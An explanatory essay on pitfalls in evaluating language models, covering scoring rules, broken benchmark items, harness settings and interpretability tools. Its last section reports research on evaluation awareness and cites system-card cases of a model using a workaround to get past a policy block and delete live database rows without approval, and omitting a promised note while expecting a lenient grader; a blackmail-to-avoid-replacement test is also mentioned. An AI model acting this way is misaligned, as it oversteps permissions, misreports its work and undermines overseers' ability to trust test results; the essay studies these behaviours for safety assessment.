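A simple attention head also computes the last expression if it multiplies each label $y_i$ by $x_i x_q$, the match between the example's input and the new one, and adds up the results. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.4 and a new input of 3, both calculations give 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6, which fits the rule "double it". Further layers can carry out further steps.

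This version of attention is *linear*: it leaves out the softmax that makes ordinary attention weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on regression problems, and a single layer learned to make almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched an improved version that also transforms the inputs. So the theory shows that suitable weights exist and also describes how these trained networks behave.

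Shen, Mishra and Khashabi asked in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2024) whether this carries over to ordinary language models. They objected that the earlier networks had trained specifically on sets of examples followed by a question, while language models train on natural text. The construction also needs weight matrices that are mostly zeros, unlike those of real models. Finally, the order of the examples doesn't affect the sum above, but it often changes language models' answers.

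Shen and colleagues then gave LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, several text classification tasks. In one condition they put the examples in the prompt, and in the other they used them to update the model's weights by gradient descent. The two methods differed in accuracy and changed the model's probabilities for the next word in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence of the two methods remains an open hypothesis for such models.

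Defenders can reply that this was the wrong comparison. In the construction, gradient descent adjusts $w$, a small *inner* model that exists only in the activations, so updating LLaMA's own weights should not be expected to have the same effect. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2024) identifies a specific difference. When a transformer processes a prompt, each layer can use only results from the layers below it, whereas ordinary gradient descent adjusts the lower layers using information from the layers above. A version of gradient descent with the same restriction as the transformer matched in-context learning significantly better. The objection about training data also has a partial answer, because von Oswald and other colleagues had reported in 2023 that networks trained to predict the next item in number sequences also developed gradient-based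 procedures. Such sequences are still far from natural text, however.

These replies leave the hypothesis possible but don't provide much evidence for it. Deutch and colleagues also found that earlier measurements of similarity between in-context learning and gradient descent gave comparable scores for untrained models, which can't learn in context. If defenders may choose any inner model and any error measure after seeing the results, almost any behaviour could count as gradient descent. They would have to specify both in advance for a language model, as von Oswald and colleagues did for regression. Sensitivity to the order of the examples rules out the version of gradient descent in the construction, but not versions that take examples one at a time, because those also depend on order.

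Even for regression, deeper transformers may be doing something closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent. Fu and colleagues reported in 2023 that the error of a trained transformer's predictions fell from layer to layer at about the rate of Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error. This was much faster than gradient descent allows.

The construction is still correct, and it describes the simplest trained networks well. Its scope has narrowed, because a result about linear attention and regression doesn't automatically apply to a language model processing film reviews. Where the construction does apply, it predicts that doubling every label in the prompt will exactly double the answer and that reordering the examples will leave the answer unchanged. Anyone who extends the theory to a deeper network or a language model also has to predict how quickly the error falls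 from one layer to the next. Researchers can compare that rate with the error reduction per step of gradient descent and of alternative algorithms.

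## Finding the source of a disagreement

Comparing a language model's error with several candidate algorithms, layer by layer, takes a lot of work, which is wasted if the disagreement came from a faulty answer key. Duhem pointed out that logic doesn't identify which assumption is false, so researchers can check the assumptions in any order and may as well start with those that are easiest to check.

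Researchers can start by rescoring saved answers, which takes almost no effort. Having experts review the test questions takes longer but needs no new runs. The harness and its limits come next, because checking them usually means running the model again. Researchers should then make sure that the account and the test concern the same inputs and the same question. This takes only careful reading, but it is hard to do before they know what the test actually measured. If a disagreement persists, they need an experiment on which the remaining explanations predict different results, and this usually takes the most effort.

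### The scoring rule

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) drew attention to tasks on which small models do no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly do well. A natural explanation is that something changes inside networks at that size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed instead that the scoring rule produces the jump.

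Suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. An exact-match rule gives a point only if every token is right, so

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} = L(1-p)$$

For answers of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability that a token is right | Exact-match accuracy | Wrong tokens per answer |
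|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three errors per answer but hardly changes the accuracy, while going from 0.80 to 0.95 removes only one and a half and raises accuracy by 49 points. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will most likely score zero on 100 questions and appear to have no ability.

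Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy showed the usual jump with size on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, roughly the number of token changes needed to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match.

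Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the jumps others had reported there appeared under exact match or under a multiple-choice score that is 1 if the right option is the most probable and 0 otherwise. When they used a measure based on probabilities to rescore multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared. The rescoring matters because the 92% figure alone could simply mean that test designers often choose these two measures.

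The formula is only approximate, as they admit, because errors within an answer are not independent. If a model with $p = 0.95$ made all its errors in the same 5% of answers, its accuracy would be 95% instead of 60%.

People who think that some jumps are real have questioned the replacement measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, points out that answering 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724 is only one token off, but wrong by 7,000. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), token edit distance barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones on a word-unscrambling task and correlated poorly with exact match. A smooth curve for a measure like this doesn't show that the ability to solve the task grew smoothly.

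Wei and colleagues had also anticipated part of the objection. On three BIG-Bench tasks that require a written answer, they found jumps even under measures that give partial credit. This evidence isn't decisive, because Schaeffer and colleagues count one of those measures, a version of ROUGE, among those that can produce jumps by themselves.

Exact match is also a reasonable measure. Someone who needs a correct ten-token answer sees the failure rate fall from nine in ten to one in ten. But that drop doesn't show that the network changed abruptly. Showing that requires evidence from a measure that can't itself create the jump, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested.

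### The test items

Even if the scoring rule is sound, the questions may be bad. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which models repair real faults in open-source Python programs. A repair counts as correct if the program passes tests that the model can't see. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. That could mean models were approaching the limit of their ability, or that the remaining problems were unsolvable.

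OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one problem's tests needed a function with the name `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used another name failed.
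- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra behaviour. One description asked for a single fault to be fixed, but the tests checked for three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

If nobody could pass those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest possible score on the benchmark without it would be 83.6%. A model at 80.9% would have had almost no room to raise its score, so the slowdown in scores was poor evidence that the models themselves were improving more slowly.

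OpenAI also found a fault that raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter appeared in a later version of the software. Every model that OpenAI probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Nobody can tell from a model's published score whether the bad tests lowered it more than the leaked solutions raised it.

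Even a careful review does not guarantee good items. Three experts looked at each of the 1,699 candidate problems for SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had a similar problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. A perfect mathematician would score only about 67% on a test whose answer key is wrong for a third of the questions, so the old scores had made the models look weaker than they were.

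Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcement, says that scores rose across the board but rankings stayed broadly similar. The old scores were therefore probably still a sound guide to which of two models was better at mathematics, but not to how much research-level mathematics a model could do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the new version as showing a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities, but for models that Epoch AI had already tested, the increase came from changes to the questions.

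### The harness

On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same test, 62.7% and 99.9%. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how efficiently a model plays compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference by the harness. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses *compaction*, which means summarising a conversation when it gets too long. The scores depended on how much reasoning ARC Prize let the model do:

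| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures therefore come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. Changing only the harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort.

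OpenAI had noticed the effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. As a result, the model had to work out each game afresh on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize ran the September comparison itself and found an effect in the same direction.

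This probably also explains why reasoning effort mattered so much in one column of the table and so little in the other. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning needs effort to recover it. Still, scores close to 100% leave little room for differences between settings, so the second column doesn't prove that effort is useless when the model keeps its earlier reasoning.

Both scores are valid. The higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do when people run it as its developer intended, while the lower one is better for comparing companies because it comes from an interface that treats all models alike. It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that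 harness, which is still a large improvement. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them.

### Output limits and puzzles without a solution

A 2025 dispute involved bad test items, limits on output and a disagreement about the question. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors, each with their own agent, have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

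Each model did well up to a certain problem size, beyond which its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that size the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Claude Opus wrote most of it, and Lawsen later said it was a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. Each objection still has to be judged separately, and one was plainly correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet the models got zero for failing to solve it. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs.

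Another objection was that the models ran out of space. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about ten tokens, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens could write out the 4,095 moves for 12 disks but not the 8,191 for 13. Shojaee and colleagues therefore dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, and at eight disks the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255. A model that runs out of space stops with a correct but unfinished list, so an early wrong move needs another explanation. Lawsen suggests that the models chose to cut their answers short, which could explain some missing moves but not illegal ones.

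A small error rate per move could explain these collapses. The puzzles are scored all-or-nothing, so the same arithmetic applies as for exact match. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 8% with eight and almost none with ten, without any change in how it reasons. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the errors came from sampling by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with sampling it solved 18.2% of those puzzles. Sampling therefore did not cause the collapse, although a network can also make mistakes at temperature zero.

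A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, however. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. It also solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty for these models. The researchers say they use it only to compare sizes of the same puzzle.

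Lawsen also asked several models for a short *program* that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports that they nearly always succeeded. He ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The bigger problem is that many textbooks contain programs for this puzzle, so a model could have memorised one. Writing the program shows that a model can state the method, but the original test measured whether it could carry the method out. By the standard for discounting, Lawsen removed the suspected obstacle but may also have supplied the missing ability.

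A later paper, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), removed the obstacle more carefully by splitting the Tower of Hanoi into stages and asking for only a few moves at a time, with three to ten disks. The model still ran into trouble at around eight disks, so long answers can't have been the whole cause. It also solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs, when a solution existed. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because so many pairs need a boat that holds at least four. Two pairs can then cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, without leaving anyone with the wrong agent. A puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two is harder, though far smaller.

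In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), the model moved one disk at a time with a software tool that kept track of the position, but its performance still collapsed. *LEAD* (2026) uses a more informative design, in which the prompt contains the best strategy and the model has to write down the position after every move. This separates two kinds of error that a plain list of moves mixes together. If the model picks the wrong move from a correctly recorded position, it has misapplied the strategy. If it picks the right move and then records the wrong position, it has made a bookkeeping error.

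The scores of zero on impossible puzzles were therefore worthless as evidence, and those on puzzles with more than 12 disks were suspect. The failures on smaller puzzles were still failures after the checks, at least for the models of early 2025. They are good evidence that those models could not reliably carry out a long procedure by themselves, but much weaker evidence about reasoning in general, which the paper's title and much of the reaction were about.

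Part of the argument was about a separate question, whether to consider a language model with or without the tools it normally has, such as the ability to run code. In The Decoder, Lawrence Chan asks why anyone should consider a model without them. Shojaee and colleagues compare his objection to that of a student who doesn't want to do integration by hand in an exam because software can do it. Both positions are reasonable. Chan wants to know what a complete system can do, and Shojaee and colleagues want to know what the model can do without help, so neither side's experiments could answer the other's question.

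### Finding a fact and changing it

Two results about a network's internals can mismatch in the same way. A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" must hold that information somewhere. To locate it, researchers use *causal tracing*. They add noise to the activations for "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answers "Paris". Then they restore the original activations at one layer and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. If a lot returns, they say the fact is localised at that layer.

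Other researchers want to *edit* the fact, for example by changing the weights in one layer so that the model answers "Rome". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that how strongly a fact is localised to a layer barely predicts how well an edit there works, and that editing other layers can work better than editing the one where tracing found the fact.

Both results can be correct because tracing measures how much a layer's activations contribute to the model's current answer, while editing depends on how far changing the layer's weights can shift that answer. As a simplified example, suppose that "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 logits and that layer 5 supplies 3 of them. Layer 10 supplies none, but it can still detect the Eiffel Tower in the activations it receives. Someone could therefore edit layer 10's weights so that it adds 6 logits to "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower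 comes up. "Rome" would then lead by 2, even though layer 10 had no part in the original answer. Deleting layer 5's contribution instead would leave "Paris" ahead by 1.

The results conflict only if one assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Many researchers had relied on a similar assumption when they treated a successful edit at a location as confirmation that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues point out that such an edit doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best choice, or that edits work better where localisation is stronger. They weren't aware of anyone who had checked.

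A defender of localisation can't use this reply for every claim, though. If "the fact is stored in layer 5" means that changing layer 5 is the way to change what the model believes, then the editing results count against it. The claim avoids this problem only if it is limited to what tracing measured. The same care is needed when the account and the measurement involve different inputs. For example, if an account has been tested only on sums with easy carries, its predictions about sums with hard carries are untested.

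### An experiment that separates the explanations

Rescoring did not settle whether some abilities really appear at a threshold. If the jumps come only from all-or-nothing scoring, the probability a model assigns to the right answer should rise steadily even while its accuracy stays at chance. If the ability is absent below the threshold, that probability should stay flat too.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them repeatedly during training. They plotted performance against the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rather than against size. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a small model did as well as a large one with the same loss.

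Du and colleagues found that performance improved from the start on eight of their twelve tests. On the other four, which were school and professional exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. On the two sets of multiple-choice exams, they also measured the probability of the correct option. This probability stayed flat until the same threshold, then began to rise, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the pattern on these tests.

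A second continuous measure, the *Brier score*, was by contrast already improving above the threshold, but it can improve without the model getting any better at identifying the correct option. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it instead gives every option 25%, the score improves to 0.75, although the average probability of the correct option is 25% in both cases. Du and colleagues note more generally that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance. Schaeffer and colleagues also used this score to get their smooth curves for LaMDA, so some of that smoothness may have come from models becoming less overconfident.

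Their result supports thresholds but not sudden leaps, because performance climbed gradually after the loss passed 2.2. The flat stretch before that may also be an average of opposite trends. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that, as models grow, they at first get better at easy questions and worse at hard ones, which roughly cancel out in the average. If that happened here, the models were changing all along, and scoring easy and hard questions separately could have shown it.

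*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at about the same point in training, even though the loss showed nothing unusual. This is evidence that training can reorganise a network quickly, though the measures are not independent confirmations because they all describe the same training. The original claim was that larger models suddenly gain abilities, which this result doesn't directly address.

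### Checking welcome results too

Every check in this procedure can introduce bias if people use it only when they dislike the result. OpenAI looked into the ARC-AGI-3 harness because the score was puzzlingly low. It audited SWE-bench Verified after progress had slowed, and it looked for bad tests only among problems that a model often failed. The faults it found were real, but this kind of search mostly finds faults that make models look worse than they are, because a test that is too lenient produces a pass and would not have been examined.

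Suppose, for example, that a model can solve 70% of the problems on a benchmark of 100, but ten problems have tests that reject every answer and another ten have tests that accept every answer. The model gets 0 on the first ten, 10 on the second ten and 56 on the other 80, for a score of 66. Someone who repairs only the tests it failed will raise the first ten from 0 to 7 and report 73, while repairing both kinds gives the correct score of 70. The one-sided audit turns a score that was 4 points too low into one that is 3 points too high, and also makes the benchmark look more trustworthy.

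Researchers should decide on the checks before they see the outcome. They should write down the scoring rule, the harness and its limits, and how they will choose the items for review. The sample should include problems that the model passed, and the reviewers shouldn't know which ones those are. Researchers should also say in advance which result of a follow-up experiment would count against each explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues came close to this when they derived three predictions from their formula and then tested them. Lawsen never said what a failure of his program test would have meant.

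Unexpected faults, like the impossible River Crossing puzzles, will still turn up later, and researchers should remove a bad item even if the plan didn't mention it. But they should remove it for every model and rescore the earlier results, as Epoch AI did for a selection of models after correcting FrontierMath. Likewise, when testing a theoretical account, researchers who would search the harness for a fault after their circuit failed to predict a score should search it just as hard after a correct prediction.

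## Weighing internal readings against behaviour in safety assessments

An AI company testing a new model for dangerous behaviour hopes to find none, so a clean result deserves particular scrutiny. The model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. Rescoring the answers or checking the test harness can't rule this out, because a model that always behaves well can produce the same transcript as one that behaves well only in tests. Researchers therefore also look at the model's activations.

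An *internal reading* is a statement about a model's state, such as "the model suspects a test", that researchers obtain by applying an interpretability tool to its activations. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions the test. When the transcript shows no problem but the internal reading is worrying, assessors have to decide how much weight to give each, which depends on how the tool produces its statements.

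### From an activation to a sentence

Anthropic often uses a natural-language autoencoder for this purpose, one of the tools that didn't help predict behaviour in the CHIVE experiments. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train it as follows:

1. Run the model under study on some text and record its activation $h$ at one token, typically about two thirds of the way through the layers.
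2. Give $h$ to the *verbaliser*, a copy of the model, by placing it in a prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages about it.
3. Give these passages, but not $h$, to the *reconstructor*, another copy of the model that stops at the layer $h$ came from. It produces an activation of its own, $\hat{h}$.
4. Adjust both copies. The reconstructor learns to bring $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward for passages that lead to a close match.

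The score is the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

The autoencoders for three Claude models reached reconstruction scores of 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where always returning the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

This score does not require readable text, and without initial training the verbaliser writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train it to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read a text up to some token and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. These summaries are guesses, and a penalty during later training keeps the verbaliser close to their style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Anthropic writes in its public announcement,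 *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". But if a description sounds like a report of a thought, this is partly because the verbaliser was trained to write that way.

### What the descriptions establish

A high score shows that the descriptions contain a lot of information about the activation. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowers the score only slightly, so the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning rather than in a private code between the two copies.

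The descriptions can suggest causes that nobody had thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began. Researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English, paired with answers left in the original language. This faulty data is their evidence for the cause, but they might not have looked for it without the descriptions.

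However, descriptions often contain false details. One description, produced for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But they could only check claims about the text the model had read, because there is no transcript of its thoughts to compare with a claim like "the model is trying to avoid detection".

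The training score can't fill this gap because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, a description can identify an activation while misdescribing what it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from descriptions worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text also worsened it more than deleting false claims unrelated to the text. Šekrst and Geld think this suggests that the score rewards closeness rather than truth.

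In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained the tool on the small model Qwen3-8B. The reconstructions kept improving during training, but after an early improvement the descriptions became less informative about the period a text came from and the method the model might be using on a mathematics problem. They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones near the end of training. This made the checkable claims much more accurate, but a judge can't reward true claims about the model's thinking that it has no way to check.

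There is also a result in the tool's favour. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B named a writer's native language or a book's historical period more accurately from the descriptions than from the text itself. So the tool can bring out information that a model has but doesn't report when asked.

Researchers can test a description of a model's internal state by editing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in an experiment where Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This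 is good evidence that the state affects the choice, although the effect was sensitive to small details and apparently didn't recur in the public version of the model. It doesn't show that the state is a belief about rewards because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, a plain representation of the instructions would respond to the same edit in the same way.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings change when that belief should change. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and generated a description for each token. They counted the model as aware of testing in a transcript if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions.

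On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware of being tested, based on readings of the model's internal activations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers steered the model's activations towards or away from awareness, the readings rose or fell accordingly. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the readings fell or stayed the same in every case, though some changes were within the noise.

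These results support the claim that the tool detects some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only artificial wording or a benchmark's format would also pass all these checks. If so, a reading could be high when a model represents a prompt as odd but doesn't represent the possibility that it is a test.

The absolute percentages mean little. If the grader wrongly flagged just 1% of descriptions, independently of one another, 39% of transcripts would count as aware through error alone, because one flag among 50 descriptions is enough. The true error rate is probably much lower, given the result for coding work, but that comparison included only 50 transcripts, so the share of ordinary transcripts that count as aware could still be above 10%. The measure can also miss awareness. On a test in which the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid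 replacement, the model stated its suspicion more often than the readings showed it, and even the readings from tokens right next to such a statement showed no sign of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

### Suppressing the awareness in Opus 4.6

A more direct approach is to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers recorded activations for pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and one describing an AI in an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two sets of activations is a vector that should represent being in a test. They made four such vectors from different prompts and subtracted one at a time from the model's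 activations at every layer, at about a tenth of the size of a typical activation. Much stronger changes would have made the outputs strange. For comparison, they also subtracted vectors made from unrelated pairs of prompts, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

| Test | Effect of suppressing awareness |
|---|---|
| Automated audits: helping with misuse, obeying harmful instructions from an operator | Clear increase with one of the four vectors |
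| Automated audits: seeking power or self-preservation, deceiving users unprompted | Smaller increase |
| Blackmail and two other tests of harmful acts by an AI agent | Stayed near zero |
| Misleading a user when instructed to, flattering a user | Stayed near zero |
| Questions about practical biology | No significant change in accuracy |

The vector that changed the audit results came from the pair about testing and ordinary conversation. It also made the model mention tests less often. With this vector applied, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 normally did, but less than Sonnet 4.5. The unrelated vectors had much smaller effects, so general damage from the intervention probably doesn't explain the increase in misbehaviour.

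Anthropic offers two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in deployment than in tests, because real requests look less like tests. Alternatively, thinking about tests may be part of how the model recognises an attempt at misuse, and it would do the same with real users. In that case, suppressing the representation would have disabled a safeguard that normally works.

If the second interpretation is right, signs of evaluation awareness should be common when real users make harmful requests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included real traffic flagged by filters for harmful content or attempts to get around safeguards, and the readings there were low, though not zero. This counts somewhat against the second interpretation, but not decisively, because the autoencoder and the vector may not measure the same state. A better test would be to subtract the vector while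 the model handles realistic harmful requests. If the model became more compliant there too, the representation would be helping it refuse such requests outside tests.

The results near zero are also weaker evidence than they seem. On the blackmail test, the researchers used an activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about activations, to look for test awareness that the model didn't mention. The oracle reported very high rates of awareness without suppression and fairly high rates with suppression, even though the suppressed model had almost stopped mentioning tests. Opus 4.6 may therefore have refrained from blackmail because it still recognised the test. But the oracle may overstate these rates. It gives high rates on a test where the autoencoder seemed to miss much of the awareness, and asking an oracle about awareness can prompt it to report some.

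The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, faced the same problem with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reproduces its findings. AISI had made its scenarios more realistic, and in its main test Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test only 9.8% of the time. But when AISI asked it to tell real conversations from artificial copies of them, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. AISI adds that there is some evidence that models can act on evaluation awareness without mentioning it, so it can't be confident that good behaviour in its tests is representative of deployment. The 95% result shows that the artificial conversations contain cues the model can use to recognise a test when asked, though not that it notices them unprompted.

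### Two readings from Claude Opus 5

In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic describes the model as its most aligned so far on its automated behavioural audit, but also reports internal readings that are harder to reconcile with that verdict. A Claude model with access to an autoencoder searched transcripts for places where the activations seemed to contradict the model's stated reasoning or contain more than it expressed. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the result. The main themes included trying to satisfy a hidden grader, awareness that an action was destructive or went beyond the request, awareness of making up facts, and consent that no user had given.

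In one example, the model was auditing expenses and found that a single receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count the receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the autoencoder's descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without a note.

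In another example, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database. The model considered using a workaround or asking the user to delete the rows, then used the workaround without asking. Just before it acted, the descriptions suggested that it believed the user had already approved, but the transcript contains no such approval.

Anthropic's monitoring systems had already flagged these transcripts as concerning, so the examples can't show how common such states are, and Anthropic reports no rates. The examples also don't show whether anything worrying lies behind transcripts that look clean, which is the main question for someone who distrusts the behavioural tests. To find out, researchers would have to run the same search on a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

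The activations also came from an earlier snapshot of the model, so the finding may not hold for the released version. Later training may have removed the habit of imagining approval or made it more common. The tool itself probably works on both versions, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that autoencoders trained for one model still work on lightly retrained versions of it, with little loss in variance explained.

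### The counterfactual behind a belief

The reading about approval seems to make the deletion less alarming, because a model that wrongly thought it had permission made a mistake rather than knowingly ignoring a rule. Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims of this kind often imply a counterfactual. Their example, from another system card, is the claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it thought doing so was illegitimate.

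In the database case, the reading implies that Opus 5 would have asked first if it had not imagined the approval. Researchers could test this by stating in the prompt that the user has approved nothing and running the task many times. If the model still used the workaround just as often, the imagined approval would explain little, even if the reading was correct. The expense audit needs a similar test. If the model left out the note because it expected a lenient grader, telling it that a strict accountant will check every line should make it include the note. A neutral reminder to mention overlaps should work just as well if the model merely forgot.

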